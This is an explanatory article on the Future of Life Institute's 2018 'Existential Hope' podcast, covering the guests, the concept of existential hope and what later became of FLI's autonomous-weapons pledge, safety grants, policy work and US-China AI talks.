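# "Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond": the Future of Life Institute's December 2018 podcast and what happened afterwards

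## What was the episode, who spoke, and what does "existential hope" mean?

*Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* is a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 21 December 2018. The host, Ariel Conn, asked six people what technology could do for humanity, which futures they would want and what made them hopeful. The episode runs for two hours and six minutes.

FLI is a nonprofit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran it in its early days, according to FLI's *About us*. It now has more than 35 full-time staff, who lobby governments, make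 grants and try to inform the public.

Much of this work concerns existential risk, the chance of an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the value its future could have had. A nuclear war that nobody survived would qualify, and so would a permanent world dictatorship, even though people would go on living under it. Conn opened the episode by saying that she and her colleagues worry about these risks because they expect a wonderful future if humanity gets past them. The episode was meant to be about that future.

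FLI's podcast normally had two guests. For this episode, Conn interviewed six over a few days and merged the recordings into one programme. The guests do not respond to one another, although it sounds like a round table, so disagreements can pass without comment. For example, Tegmark wants humanity to rally around a shared vision, while Allison Duettmann thinks people should not yet settle on one conception of the good. The programme also has no sceptic. Two of the guests had co-founded the institute that made it, Conn was helping a third with a project, and a fourth, Josh Clark, had built much of his own series on the ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Conn herself said she was speaking from "something of a bubble".

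Although this was a year-end episode, little of it is about 2018. Only Aguirre and Tegmark look back at the year, briefly naming a handful of FLI's own projects. *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018), a companion article published the same day, covers the year in one paragraph. By contrast, in *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), released exactly a year earlier, FLI's own team reviewed their work from 2017. FLI returned to its own team for *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), so the 2018 episode differs from the other two in having outside guests.

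### The guests

| Guest | Role in December 2018 | Main subject in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; co-founder of FLI | Which social problems technology can make easier to solve |
| Max Tegmark | Professor of physics and AI researcher at MIT; co-founder and president of FLI | Steering technology towards a future people want |
| Gaia Dempsey | Entrepreneur; her newest venture was 7th Future | Worldbuilding, a group method for working out a plausible future world in detail |
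| Allison Duettmann | Researcher and programme coordinator at the Foresight Institute; creator of existentialhope.com | A "voluntary world" in which humans and AIs with different values cooperate freely |
| Josh Clark | Co-host of the podcast *Stuff You Should Know*; maker of the ten-part series *The End of the World* | What he learned about existential risks, and getting people to talk about them |
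| Anders Sandberg | Senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | What physics allows: settling space, and whether anyone else is out there |

Tegmark and Aguirre still lead FLI. FLI's *Our people* now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tegmark, the president in 2018, as founder and chair. Both have kept their university work. Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at Santa Cruz, according to FLI's *Anthony Aguirre*. James Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, still introduces Tegmark by his MIT title. Sandberg's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Conn no longer appears among FLI's staff, and Gus Docker now hosts the podcast.

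### Where the term comes from

"Existential hope" began as a technical term in a four-page report from Sandberg's institute. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) set out to define existential risk and identified its opposite in the process. Their definition of existential hope depends on their definition of existential risk.

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so defining the risk means deciding which events count as catastrophes. The simplest definition counts only events that end the existence of our descendants. "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" gives a counterexample. A totalitarian regime takes over the earth, watches everybody, and leaves no chance of rebellion or escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and everyone dies. Under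 the simple definition, only the eruption is an existential catastrophe, but the worst of the damage came when the regime locked itself in, and by the time of the eruption there was very little left to lose.

Bostrom's definition handles this case better. It covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The regime destroys that potential on the day it takes over, so the definition correctly dates the catastrophe to that day.

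Cotton-Barratt and Ord then changed one detail, supposing that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since everyone has the same reasons to avoid this regime as to avoid the inescapable one. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does escape, because then the loss was not permanent. They concluded that the problem lies in Bostrom's wording, which treats potential as something humanity either has or has lost, when it can also shrink.

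So they switched to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Value" here means whatever we care about and want in the world, and the report does not try to settle what that is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and the good future has a 90% chance. The expected value is then 90. When the regime takes power, it leaves a 1% chance of escape into the good future, so the expected value drops to 1. If escape later becomes impossible, it drops to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count both drops as existential catastrophes. The second is only one point, but their definition depends on the fraction of expected value lost, and that point was all that remained.

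If a catastrophe is a drop in expected value, an event can also raise expected value. "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" uses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe". On the same invented scale, suppose a future worth 100 has a 10% chance, so the expected value is 10. Then an unforeseen event raises the chance to 90% and the expected value to 90. The good future is now more likely but no better than it was, and nobody need be any happier on the day of the event.

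In the report, existential hope is the chance of such an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's clearest past example is the origin of life, after which the planet's future may have become worth far more. They add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. More generally, they count getting past any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for a very improbable step between dead matter and a lasting civilisation.

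### Is the opposite of a catastrophe a useful idea?

"Existential hope" may be only a more cheerful name for existential risk. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers this question near the end of *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of definitions. She accepts that the notion makes sense. If humanity falls under a catastrophic regime and unexpectedly escapes, the notion gives us a neat way to describe this, as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. But she doubts whether it gives anyone a reason to do anything new.

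Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested a division of labour in which some people reduce existential risk by averting particular threats, while others increase existential hope by making the world well prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the link between preparedness and existential hope obscure. She seems right, because if what comes is more danger, preparing for it is just a general way of reducing risk.

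She also gives a simple model in which the two aims often coincide. The model involves a development that would make the future much better. To use invented numbers again, the future's expected value is 90 if the development happens and 10 if it does not. How these two values compare with the present expected value depends on how likely people already think the development is.

| Chance of the development | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it does not |
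|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 | +79.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 50 | +40 | −40 |
| 99% | 89.2 | +0.8 | −79.2 |

If success and failure are equally likely, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe, so anyone who makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Both descriptions fit unless the odds are close to one extreme. When success is nearly certain, there is a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain, so only the language of risk fits, while only the language of hope fits when success is very unlikely.

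Greaves allows one more exception, because people naturally think of catastrophes as events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and might be a eucatastrophe. But it sounds strange to call never founding one a catastrophe, however much value we would lose, because no event takes place.

Her list of possible future eucatastrophes has three entries: settling space, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI. Two of these are prominent in the episode. Clark describes humanity at a fork in the road, with friendly AI and a future of billions of years on one side and ruin on the other. Unless the odds are already extreme, this case belongs in the middle row of the table, and working for the good outcome is the same as working against the bad one. The idea of existential hope then mostly adds motivation. It would add a separate agenda only if some unlikely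 eucatastrophes were worth pursuing, and Greaves leaves open whether there are any that people could make noticeably more likely with reasonable resources.

### What the guests meant by it

Duettmann is the only guest who cites the report. She credits Cotton-Barratt and Ord with the term and correctly gives its meaning as the chance of something extremely good happening. She then asks a different question, "do you think you can save the future?" She says someone who answers yes will probably spend a lifetime trying, while someone who answers no is free to enjoy the time there is, though she doubts that anybody could enjoy it while suspecting that they might have made a difference. She argues that trying and failing is much better than going extinct because one person never used an idea or skill that was needed. This argument from regret has force for someone who might have such an idea or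 skill, but she does not say how likely that is for any given listener, and for most people it must be very unlikely.

At the end Conn asked what existential hope meant to each of them, and hardly anyone answered with a probability.

Sandberg came nearest to the 2015 idea. He contrasted existential hope with existential risk, which threatens to wipe out the future or make it much smaller than it could be. Existential hope, he said, "means that maybe the future is grander than we expect", with opportunities that nobody has seen yet. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. By their definition, finding out that the future was always going to be grand is not a eucatastrophe, because the odds have not changed. Sandberg's "wonderful surprises" seem to cover both such discoveries and events that do change the odds.

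Tegmark described existential hope as hoping for an inspiring future, envisioning it, and then doing everything possible to bring it about. Duettmann's answer was similar. She spoke of choosing to make a difference without any guarantee of success, because not trying is not an option. Both answers describe a resolve to act rather than an estimate of the odds. Events after 2018 could prove an estimate or a particular expectation wrong, but they could not show that the resolve was mistaken.

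Aguirre spoke of giving humanity room to keep improving its culture, towards a society that supports everyone's freedom, compassion and enlightenment. He called this a steady process, which is very different from Tolkien's sudden turn. Many small gains could add up to the same rise in expected value, but none of them would be a eucatastrophe on its own.

Dempsey found the phrase unusual and heard in it the sense of "existential" that comes from existentialism. To her it meant that people can find meaning in their lives and will still be able to in the very long term, and she called it the opposite of nihilism. Her example was *Man's Search for Meaning*, Viktor Frankl's account of his time in a concentration camp, where he still found kindness and perseverance in himself and others. Her interpretation is closer to a claim about what would make a future good, and is unrelated to the odds of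 getting one.

Conn said the question was for everyone, but the transcript has no answer from Clark. The closest he comes to one is much earlier, when he says that more than a year of research into how humanity might end had left him loving people more.

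## What did the institute count as its successes in 2018, and what became of them?

When Conn asked about FLI's greatest successes of 2018, Tegmark named four. Leading AI companies and researchers had pledged not to build lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. FLI had given $2 million to research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can. California had endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles from a conference FLI held in January 2017. And FLI had found and honoured the children of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a nuclear alarm to be false.

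Two months later, Tegmark gave a darker account of the year in his introduction to *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2018. He listed the same four successes, but also wrote that three international efforts had collapsed: the UN talks on limiting autonomous weapons, the Iran nuclear deal, and the INF treaty, in which Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. These were not FLI's own failures, and an episode about hope had some reason to omit them, as the podcast did. But although FLI, which spent $3 million that year, could organise a pledge or an award by itself, it hoped both would influence governments, which were moving in the opposite direction.

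### The weapons pledge

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agree that people should never leave it to a machine to decide whether to kill someone. They promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that make this decision. They object morally that there might be nobody to hold responsible for such a killing. They also argue that these weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace, so one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world has no means of managing. They want governments to pass laws against these weapons and hold themselves to the pledge until then, though its text provides for no monitoring or penalties.

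Tegmark announced the pledge at an AI conference in July 2018, when over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). By the time of the annual report, 244 organisations and 3,187 people had signed. The pledge had 5,218 signatures in April 2026, so most of them came in the first few months.

Aguirre thought the pledge worked by creating a norm. He did not claim it had stopped anyone from building a weapon, and few of the signatories had been planning to. He compared it to biotechnology, where companies want to be known for medicines and would be ashamed to make biological weapons. He accepted that the United States needs armed forces and that some companies should supply them, but he worried about the same companies building weapons and handling everybody's data. He also said companies' promises were no substitute for regulation, which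 was probably necessary too.

An episode in South Korea that spring supports his view of how norms work. KAIST, a leading technical university, was planning an AI weapons lab with a major arms company. The AI researcher Toby Walsh organised a boycott with FLI's help, and over 50 prominent researchers from 30 countries joined. Within a week KAIST promised to do no research on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. But a university is unusually easy to shame, because it depends on the goodwill of academics abroad.

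The comparison with biotechnology also makes the pledge look better than it should. A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and no government openly invites drug companies to make them. There is no such ban on autonomous weapons, and several of the largest military powers want to develop them without restrictions.

### What the companies did next

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its head, Demis Hassabis, signed the pledge. In the same year, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025, Google replaced these principles with new ones that have no such list. The announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, does not mention weapons. It describes a global competition for leadership in AI and calls on companies and democratic governments to build AI that supports national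 security, among other goals. SiliconANGLE (2025) identifies the writers as Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

This did not break the pledge, which covered only autonomous weapons. Google's ban was a separate, wider promise that also covered weapons a person aims and fires. Even so, the change counts against Aguirre's hopes. He had found it heartening that companies were asking which uses of their technology they did not want, but one of the pledge's best-known signatories helped announce principles that no longer ruled out weapons work.

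In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to The Next Web, the contract states that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording seems to allow autonomous weapons if the oversight is good enough, while the pledge rules them out altogether.

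It is also doubtful that Google could enforce even that. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who objected that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work. In a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, they argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur without their knowledge or any power to stop them. A signatory that has promised not to "support" the use of autonomous weapons cannot know whether it is keeping that promise if it cannot see what its customer does.

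The norm has since had its hardest test, in a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which was founded after 2018 and makes the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

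On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

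Anthropic's objection was narrower than the one in the pledge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A more reliable model might one day remove that objection, but the pledge would still forbid the weapon. Anthropic's restriction was also only contractual, as the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

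The courts have split. In August the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but added that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law treats a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

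The norm Aguirre wanted partly exists. Google and OpenAI both told Axios that they too draw the line at autonomous weapons, so companies still think this limit is worth stating. But the company that insisted on it in its contract faced a government-wide ban, and Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Biotechnology companies face no comparable penalty for refusing to make biological weapons.

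### The UN talks

If Aguirre was right that regulation is probably necessary, the UN talks matter more than the signatures. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. FLI brought the pledge to the talks in August 2018, when Conn gave a statement for the signatories at a side event. The European Parliament then referred to the pledge in a resolution calling for a ban. By the end of the year, Tegmark thought the UN effort had collapsed.

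The talks have continued but have still not produced a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on one, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so at a week-long conference in Geneva in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

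The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. Tegmark said scathingly that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons enabled atrocities.

Support has grown. The pledge listed 30 states that had called for a ban by 2018, far fewer than the 100 that have backed binding rules, though such rules need not amount to a ban. But decisions require consensus, so the added support makes little difference while the main military powers object. This is a bad sign for Tegmark's wider hope that those powers would cooperate on AI. Some observers want a new process outside the convention. Supporters of a landmine ban took that route in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

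### The AGI safety grants

FLI received 181 applications for its second round of AI safety grants and funded 10. The applicants requested a total of $47 million, about 23 times what Elon Musk had donated for the round. The grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000.

One of the two largest grants went to Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, for a programme on the governance of AI. The programme grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Sandberg's Future of Humanity Institute. The centre became independent in 2021, so it continued after that institute closed.

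Owain Evans of Oxford received $225,000 for work on "factored cognition", a proposed solution to the problem that people may need to judge an AI's answers to questions too hard for them to answer themselves. The method breaks a hard question into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary, until a person, or a model trained to imitate one, can answer each piece without seeing the rest. Someone then combines these answers to answer the original question. If the method works, people need only trust many simple steps. It fails if some questions cannot be divided, perhaps because answering them takes a feel for the whole subject.

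In 2019 Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller published *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, about a training method based on this idea. The system answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, a model learns to produce the same answer in one step, and the improved model then helps with harder questions. They propose three projects, one of them on high-school mathematics, to test whether this works better than ordinary training. The report is a research plan and did not settle that question. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI used a similar approach to summarise whole books, with a model that summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries.

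The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements. He published *To Regulate or Not* with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts in 2020. In their mathematical model, developers compete to reach a powerful technology first. Each can take safety precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is bringing the largest gains, and the model shows which one spreads.

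The outcome depends heavily on how long the race lasts. If someone can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, because the prize outweighs the risk. Even then, regulation is warranted only in a middle range of risk. When disaster is very likely, developers have reason enough to be careful, and when it is very unlikely, society may gain more from their speed than it loses. In a long race, society would sometimes do better to encourage more risk-taking. The model assumes that the size of the risk is known, which is a large simplification for AGI because experts disagree about it. The model is more useful as an argument against regulating every AI race in the same way than as a guide to any particular one.

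These results are respectable for the money, but it is hard to say how much difference FLI made, because several recipients were established researchers who would probably have found other funding. None of the work made AGI "safe and beneficial", but nobody could have expected that from $2 million.

### California and the Asilomar AI Principles

Aguirre had most enjoyed seeing governments take an interest in AI in 2018, and California was the example that excited him. On 30 August 2018 the state legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in a measure called ACR 215, which FLI had worked on with Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly. The principles deal with research, ethics and longer-term issues. They include avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and cooperation among developers so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Aguirre said that FLI had not lobbied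 for the measure, and that people in the legislature had approached FLI because they wanted to do something.

ACR 215 was an Assembly Concurrent Resolution, not a "new law" as FLI's annual report calls it. Such a resolution expresses the opinion of the two houses and does not need the governor's signature. It binds nobody, so no company in California had to do anything differently.

Six years later, California nearly enacted a binding law on the most powerful models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not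 they were put to risky uses.

Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must now publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is mainly a transparency law, since developers largely choose their own safety measures. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order cannot itself repeal them.

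ACR 215 probably did little to bring this about. Kiley had left for Congress by the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, and ChatGPT had done far more than any resolution to draw legislators' attention to AI. Aguirre was right, though, that legislators were receptive. The resolution, which he and Tegmark counted as a success in itself, was at most an early sign that California's politicians might be willing to legislate.

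### Petrov and the warheads

On 26 September 1983 Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early warning station when its system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. His job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he decided that this one was a false alarm and reported it as such. Tegmark put the decision down mostly to gut instinct, but Petrov said in later interviews that he had also reasoned that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

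Tegmark said that, thanks to Petrov, 2018 was not the 35th anniversary of World War III. That is possible, but Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have had doubts of their own. The annual report's claim that he "helped avert" a war is safer.

Petrov died in 2017. FLI gave his family $50,000 at a ceremony in New York, where his daughter Elena collected the award on her first trip outside Russia. She had flown to Israel for her visa because the wait for an appointment in Moscow was 300 days. The United States refused her brother a visa, so he took part by Skype. Tegmark hoped the award would show anyone who might one day be in Petrov's position that people would be grateful to them or their families. The idea is sensible, but its effect would be almost impossible to detect.

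He also wanted the ceremony to remind people of the danger that remained. He argued that it made no sense to keep 14,000 hydrogen bombs and rely on luck year after year, and that countries should cut their arsenals to the level needed for deterrence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the world total at 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Most of the decline since 2018 came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads that they had already retired. About 9,600 warheads were still in military stockpiles, and China's arsenal had roughly doubled since 2018, to about 600. SIPRI expected the world total to start rising.

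The treaties have fared worse. The INF treaty formally ended in August 2019. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

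## What did the guests hope for from the following years, and what has happened?

When Conn asked what they were looking forward to in 2019, Tegmark spoke of cooperation and Aguirre of a proper debate about which futures people want. The other guests mentioned their hopes during the conversation. Only Sandberg gave a date soon enough to check, and it has not arrived yet. Later events therefore cannot refute most of these hopes, but they can show which ones have come closer to being fulfilled.

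### Cooperation between the great powers

Tegmark hoped that AI researchers would converge on goals that political leaders in the United States, China, Russia and Europe would also support. He thought these leaders saw the world as a zero-sum game, and so risked nuclear war and AI arms races that everybody would lose. He argued that America and China can both win if there is peace, because each wins when its own people become better off.

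This is right about wealth but not about military power, which is relative. Two governments can both expect AI to make them richer while each fears what the other's army would do with a lead.

He expected agreement to begin among scientists and spread to politicians. In January 2019, FLI held a conference on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico, the third in a series and the first with many participants from China. In FLI's December 2019 podcast episode, Tegmark said it was heartening how well everybody got along. But he feared that the planet was splitting into eastern and western zones with no communication between them, as trade fell and Chinese students found it harder to get visas.

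The scientists did converge to some extent. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Unofficial talks also led to official ones, as Tegmark had hoped. The Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, these discussions helped lead to a meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. But the official talks then stalled for two years.

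Wider summits have had mixed results. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Russia was not a signatory. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The name of the summit also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

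Relations between Washington and Beijing improved in 2026. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI but did not address the dispute over American limits on chip exports, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

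The two governments describe the dialogue differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders preferred that term to "artificial intelligence". But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

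After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer decides on every strike, or that someone once approved the software. In the same month, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN talks.

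This is more than Tegmark could have pointed to in 2018, but it is mostly an agreement to talk. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep the dialogue modest, with the two countries exchanging technical practices on matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable AI and leaving out export controls. They also want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials. Their proposal has a better chance than a grand bargain because it requires neither country to give up an advantage, but for the same reason it would do little to slow an arms race.

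### Who gains from AI

Tegmark also looked forward to work on how AI-driven growth could make everybody better off, "rather than some people poorer and angrier". Early evidence from the United States is not encouraging for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the large payroll company ADP and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

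The study shows that growth in AI need not benefit everybody at once, which is why Tegmark thought the question needed work. It covers one country over about three years, and does not show who will gain in the long run.

### From steering to stopping

In 2018 Tegmark described FLI's core goal as steering technology and choosing its destination. A year later he said that trying to stop technology was not the solution because "it just ain't going to happen". Instead, he said, humanity had to win what he called the wisdom race, by making its wisdom in managing technology grow faster than the technology's power.

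In March 2023 FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

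FLI asked for more in October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Yao and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. By autumn 2026 FLI had held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which it promoted by asking what Bannon and Bernie Sanders agree on.

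Tegmark could say his views are consistent, because a ban on superintelligence leaves most technology alone and a pause gives people time to gain the wisdom to manage AI. But the strategy has changed a great deal. In 2018 he hoped that experts would agree and leaders would follow. FLI now also seeks public support, which suggests that it no longer expects expert agreement to be enough.

Tegmark had foreseen part of this problem. In December 2019 he advised people working on AI policy not to despair if politicians ignored them. He said they should work out detailed plans and build consensus among experts, because something bad would eventually happen and leaders would then need those plans. His advice is realistic about politics, but it depends on the first disaster being small enough to learn from.

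The same episode includes an example of what he thought personal contact could do. FLI had invited supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons to a workshop at Tegmark's house and asked them to write down anything they all agreed on. He thought they might well agree on nothing, but they published a roadmap whose proposals included a possible moratorium and steps to stop the weapons spreading. However, these experts could change their minds without consulting anyone, unlike the diplomats in Geneva.

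### Talking about the end of the world

Clark wanted people to be able to talk seriously about existential risk without seeming "nuts". He thought that was the first step towards doing anything about it. He also thought that if a podcast made someone curious enough to do a little research, that person would see that the danger was real and tell others.

A year later this had not happened among officials. Jared Brown, FLI's adviser on government affairs, said in the December 2019 episode that telling policymakers he worked on existential risk was still "quite an obscure and weird thing to say". His colleague Jessica Cussins Newman was more hopeful about the broader subject of the ethics and governance of technology, which she thought was no longer a fringe issue.

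By 2023 this had changed, at least for AI. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. In YouGov polls in 2023 and 2025, roughly four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

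Clark's hope has largely come true for AI. Worrying about it is no longer a sign of madness, because so many people share the worry and the heads of the AI companies have endorsed it. However, none of these polls measured whether people feel foolish raising the subject, which was Clark's point.

It probably did not come true in the way he expected. Podcasts such as his may have prepared some listeners, and the 2018 episode became the second most popular FLI had made. But FLI's podcasts had only a little over 200,000 listens in all of 2019. ChatGPT must have done far more to prepare people, as it did with California's legislators.

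Clark's series also covered biotechnology, and he found it extraordinarily unsettling that not every laboratory in the world has to report its accidents. People argued publicly about laboratory accidents during the COVID-19 pandemic, but mostly about where that virus came from rather than how to prevent a worse one.

### Building a future in detail

Aguirre was tired of people who "talk about talking" about what humanity should do. He complained that after the first birth from gene-edited embryos, everybody said a discussion was needed but nobody held one. He wanted people at FLI's 2019 events to debate actual futures, including the institutions people would need to start building now.

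The main attempt was Dempsey's Augmented Intelligence Summit, which Conn was helping to prepare. It used worldbuilding, which has four stages in Dempsey's version. She explained the method by imagining that all schooling had moved into virtual reality, a premise she did not believe.

1. The group gathers shared knowledge from research and experts, and uses it to choose premises. Here the premise is that every pupil in the world learns in virtual reality.
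2. They work out how connected systems would have to change by a particular date. A worldwide virtual school would need huge server farms, so they must ask what powers them and whether computing has become more efficient. They must also ask who makes the rules.
3. They record the resulting world in linked databases and pictures, so that others can use it.
4. They use that world to try out policies, products or research plans. An education ministry, for example, could see which of its present rules would stop making sense.

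Conn wondered what detention would look like. Dempsey took the question seriously because pupils would have no schoolyard to come to on a Saturday and could log out whenever they liked. The group would have to reconsider what punishments and incentives mean in such a society.

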